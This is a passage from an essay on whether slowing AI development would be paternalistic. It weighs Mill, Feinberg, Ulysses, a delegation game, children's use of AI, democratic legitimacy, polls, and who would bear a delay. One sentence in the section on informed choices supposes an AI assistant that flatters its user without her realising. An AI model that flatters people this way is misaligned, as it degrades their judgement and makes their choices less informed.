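A slowdown could be paternalistic towards the accountant even if it restricted only developers and let her keep everything she already had. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts a ban on making cigarettes as paternalism, although the ban falls on manufacturers, because its purpose is to protect smokers from a risk they accept. Advocates of slowing could reply that a slowdown may have other justifications. If the danger of losing control of AI is enough to justify one, the slowdown is not paternalistic,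 and protecting the accountant's judgement is a side effect. Advocates who want further delay for her own good still have to answer the objection.

### Which choices are informed and voluntary?

John Stuart Mill imagined a man about to cross an unsafe bridge when there is no time to warn him. Soft paternalists would stop him only to find out whether he knows about the danger, and would let him cross if he knows and still wants to. Hard paternalists would sometimes stop him even then. Joel Feinberg, the best-known defender of the soft view, held that the state may prevent people from harming themselves only when their conduct is substantially nonvoluntary, or when it needs to step in temporarily to find out whether it is voluntary, as Arneson (1980) explains in *Mill versus Paternalism*.

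Many choices to delegate pass this test. When the accountant lets her assistant compare pension schemes, she knows what she is giving up and could compare them herself. Her choice is less informed if the assistant flatters her without her realising, and less voluntary if her employer will dismiss her for working without AI. Many people also know little about the technology. In March 2026, 53% of US adults said they knew "just some" or "hardly anything" about AI (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026).

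Nobody yet knows what ten years with an AI assistant does to a person's judgement, so no choice to use one for that long can be fully informed. But the choice can still be voluntary, just as a patient can freely join a drug trial as long as she understands that the side effects are unknown.

Soft paternalism mostly supports telling people about the risks and then respecting their decisions. A pause in AI development resembles Mill's example of stopping a man who is about to cross an unsafe bridge, but delaying everyone for a year is very different from holding back one man for a minute. A pause would meet Feinberg's test only if people needed it to learn something important before choosing, and it would have to end once they had learned it.

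Mill went further in one exceptional case. He thought the law should not let people sell themselves into slavery, because they would be using their freedom to give it up permanently. This argument could justify limits on irreversible delegation to AI. It has little bearing on the accountant, who can stop using her assistant tomorrow, but more on a society that no longer has any experts to replace its AI systems.

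Mill's reasoning also helps with a tension in Krook's position. Krook objects to AGI that would run people's lives for their own good, and cites Geoffrey Hinton's comparison of such a system to an adult dealing with a three-year-old. It would be odd for a government to prevent this paternalism by being paternalistic itself. On Mill's reasoning, however, the government would be keeping people's later choices open without deciding what they should choose. This defence needs evidence that people would otherwise lose those choices permanently, and there is little such evidence for individual adults.

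### Ulysses and the mast

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He tells his crew to tie him to the mast and to ignore him if he begs them to let him go. When they refuse to untie him, they are following his own earlier decision.

People might accept limits on AI for the same reason. The accountant may want to keep reading contracts but know that she will give in and use her assistant whenever she is tired. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues similarly that people who know they neglect future benefits might agree in advance to a law that forces them to wear seat belts.

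People may use AI even if they would rather use it less. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that Americans were using AI more while their views of it were getting worse. Some of them may be in this position, though others may simply find AI useful and dislike its effects on everyone else.

Unlike Ulysses, who asked to be tied up, most people have never asked the government to slow AI for their sake. A vote to slow AI would also bind people who voted against it, including those who have thought carefully and want to delegate to AI. The accountant has milder ways to restrain herself. She could set her assistant to ask for her own reading of a contract before it offers one, or give a colleague the password. She could easily undo these arrangements, but people can also easily break a resolution to save money, and most don't think that justifies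 closing the shops.

Ulysses also knew he should be released once the ship had passed the Sirens. A pause to protect people's judgement would need an equally clear end. Otherwise, people who had agreed to a short delay could get a long one.

### When rivals delegate

People might want a limit because of competition as well as self-control, since some delegate only after their rivals do. Suppose the accountant and her colleague Ben are competing for a promotion worth 10 points to each of them. Whoever completes more work gets it, and if they complete the same amount, each has an even chance, worth 5 points. Delegating most of their work to AI would let either of them complete more, but whoever delegates would lose 3 points in judgement. The accountant's points come first in each cell.

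| | Ben does his own work | Ben delegates |
|---|---|---|
| She does her own work | 5, 5 | 0, 7 |
| She delegates | 7, 0 | 2, 2 |

Suppose Ben and another person each choose whether to do their own work or delegate it to AI. Each gets 2 points more by delegating, whatever the other does. So they both delegate and get 2 points each, when they could have had 5 each by doing their own work. Both would agree to a rule against delegating as long as it bound the other too. Such a rule is not paternalistic, because it gives them both what they want and cannot get alone.

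But the result depends on what delegation is worth to them. If delegating also saved each of them free time worth 4 points, they would each get 6 points when both delegated, and the rule would make them worse off. If only Ben valued the time, the rule would give the accountant 3 points more and Ben 1 point less. Making Ben worse off to protect her judgement may be fair, but nobody could justify it as being for his own good.

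The table also leaves out the accountants' clients. Two shops in a price war would both be better off if they agreed to stop, but the law generally forbids such agreements because customers benefit from the competition. If AI makes accountancy cheaper, a rule that suits accountants may be bad for people who need their taxes done.

Public opinion is consistent with a collective-action problem. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports an October 2026 poll, conducted with the Washington Post and Ipsos, in which 57% of US adults thought AI was bad for society, while 50% thought it was good for them personally. People might answer this way if they gained from their own use of AI but lost more from everyone else's. The results also fit other explanations, such as people finding chatbots useful but worrying about AI-generated fake videos.

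Slowing frontier development may be a poor solution even where the problem is real. The accountant's firm or profession could set a rule without making anyone else wait, although competing governments have no remedy that simple.

### Children

The objection to paternalism is weakest for children. Mill put the burden of proof on those who would interfere with a competent adult, but for children he put it on those who opposed interfering. An 11-year-old who lets a chatbot do his homework has not weighed what he fails to learn against the free time he gains, and he may never develop the judgement to do so. Making him practise reading protects his ability to make his own choices as an adult, including whether to delegate work to AI.

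This justifies protecting children, but not necessarily making adults wait. Parents, schools and lawmakers can restrict children's use of AI without restricting adults', as they do with alcohol. Many parents already make this distinction. *Dvě třetiny Američanů odmítají nová datová centra*, an article on the Czech news site iDNES.cz, retells a Washington Post interview with a 33-year-old Missouri woman who found AI very useful in a legal dispute over housing. But she had also been fooled by AI-made videos, and she doesn't want her two children to use AI as a substitute for real contact with people.

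Age limits are imperfect because children can borrow a parent's account, and strict checks make adults prove their age and give up some privacy. Children will also inherit whatever institutions adults build, and an age limit cannot help a school-leaver who finds that firms no longer train accountants. A slowdown might help him, but the reason for it would then be to protect his future options rather than to make up for his immaturity.

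### Who chose the present pace?

Advocates of slowing can make the same objection to rapid development, since a few companies are changing how everyone lives and works, and most people never agreed to it. The accountant can refuse to use an assistant, but she still has to live among firms and officials that use one. In the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), a Minnesota truck driver worried about self-driving trucks says of AI's future, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

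The lack of consent from everyone affected is a weaker objection to AI development than it may seem. Inventors have never needed the consent of everyone their inventions might affect, and if they had, people would have missed many changes they came to value. Elected governments can also regulate AI companies, and voters can punish a government that decides not to.

But elections are a blunt way to control the pace of AI. Voters choose between parties on many issues at once, and in the September poll 39% of US adults trusted neither party to do a good job on AI. The public still has a say while governments can act, but if AI develops rapidly, voters who dislike a change may not get to vote until it is hard to reverse.

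A slowdown imposed by a legislature would have a better claim to legitimacy than one that companies arrange among themselves. Lawmakers have to defend it in public, courts can review it, and voters can remove the people responsible. A single developer may decide not to train a model, since nobody has a right to make it train one. But if all the leading developers agreed to wait, customers would have no other supplier to turn to and could not vote the developers out.

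Democratic approval alone does not make it fair to slow AI. A majority cannot fairly control adults' personal choices for their own good, any more than it could choose their religion. It has more authority over shared institutions, such as courts and labour markets, where any policy leaves some people living with arrangements they would not have chosen. Limits meant to keep those institutions under human control are therefore easier to justify than limits meant to keep individuals, such as accountants, in practice at their work.

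How much a slowdown restricts people's freedom also depends on how it is enforced. Inspecting a few large data centres would affect few people. But if developers learned to train advanced systems with much less computing power, inspectors would have to watch many more firms, and perhaps individuals. At some point the inspections could restrict people's freedom more than the delay itself.

A national government also answers only to its own voters. A pause in the United States would delay new models for people in Kenya and Peru, who can't vote there. But they also have no say in American companies' decisions to go faster, so their exclusion is a reason for international agreement more than for slowing down or speeding up.

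### What the polls can and cannot settle

US polls show wide support for caution. The table below paraphrases the questions. It includes a Fox News poll, reported in *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025), and a poll from the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on AI and so has an interest in the result.

| Poll | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
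| AP-NORC, 24–28 September 2026 | 2,140 US adults | How fast is AI developing? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos, 9–13 October 2026 | 2,545 US adults | How high is the risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI? | 62% high |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Registered US voters | Develop AI carefully to manage risks, or rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China? | About 80% carefully, 20% rapidly |
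| Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | US adults | Pause advanced AI immediately until safety is proven? | Just under two-thirds in favour |

The October 2026 question comes closest to asking about autonomy, and majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans saw a high risk. But people can think a risk is high without wanting to delay AI because of it. Those who say AI is developing too fast may want slower adoption, stricter rules or fewer data centres, but no limit on training.

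The wording also affects the answers. Fox News' question made people choose between caution and staying ahead of China, so nobody could choose both. The Future of Life Institute's question mentioned safety but not what people would give up by waiting. A fairer question would ask whether people would accept a one-year delay in new medical treatments in exchange for a stated reduction in the risk to their judgement.

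Opinion is also unsettled. Gallup (2026) found that Americans' views of AI had become less favourable after improving for two years. In the September poll, people under 30 expressed more concern than people over 60, but Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* describes another survey in which people aged 65 and over were the most likely to say that AI was advancing too quickly.

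Experience with AI does not clearly make people better judges of it. A Chapman University survey found that people who use AI a lot worry about it less, according to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026). They may have learned that the dangers are exaggerated, been enthusiasts from the start, or adapted their preferences to a life that depends on AI.

Even a perfect poll would not make a slowdown legitimate, because it would show what people wanted on one day, and they could answer without hearing from those who would lose from a slowdown. A legislature that heard from those people, published its reasons and set an end date would have a stronger claim to act on everyone's behalf. The polls are still evidence against the idea that the public wants the present pace.

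### Who would bear the delay?

For some people, AI increases autonomy. Suppose a blind man has always relied on his sister to read his letters. With an AI assistant that reads them aloud, he can decide for himself whether to tell her about a medical result or a debt. He still depends on the assistant, but he has more control over his own affairs. A gain like this may be very large for a small group of people, so a national poll could easily miss it.

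People who cannot afford experts may gain too. A tenant facing eviction may have to choose between an AI assistant's advice and none. Krook cites one study in which people preferred a chatbot's legal advice to a lawyer's, and another in which they were willing to use chatbots for questions about tenancy, tax and traffic law, but not divorce. He takes this as evidence that people are handing over their decisions. It could equally show that people are getting help they would otherwise go without. Neither interpretation is certain, because people can prefer bad advice. Nor does either study show whether the advice left anyone better able to run their own life.

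The gains from AI also don't automatically go to those who need them most. In January 2026, 26% of US voters said AI had helped them personally, 20% said it had harmed them, and 53% said it had made little difference, according to Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* (2026). Fathers (46%) and men under 45 (43%) were among the most likely to say it had helped, while nonwhite women (33%) and mothers (29%) were the most likely to say it had harmed them. These are people's own impressions, and those who said AI had helped them did not necessarily gain autonomy.

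During a slowdown, the blind man and the tenant would keep their assistants but miss improvements, such as a system that could control a robotic arm or handle a whole court case reliably. People who don't yet use AI because their connection is poor or it works badly in their language might gain more from wider access to current models than from faster progress at the frontier. But that progress can make capable models cheaper, so a slowdown could affect these people too.

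Slowing AI would most burden the people with the fewest alternatives. Rich people could still hire lawyers, tutors and carers while they waited. Old or ill people would be more likely than others to lose years of life or health to the delay. Some professionals, such as accountants, would gain because the delay would protect their fees and jobs.

A government could reduce this unfairness by spending more on legal aid and personal assistance during a slowdown, and by paying for access to existing models. It could also exempt systems built for narrow medical or assistive purposes. The exemption would achieve less if the best of those systems needed the frontier models the government was delaying.
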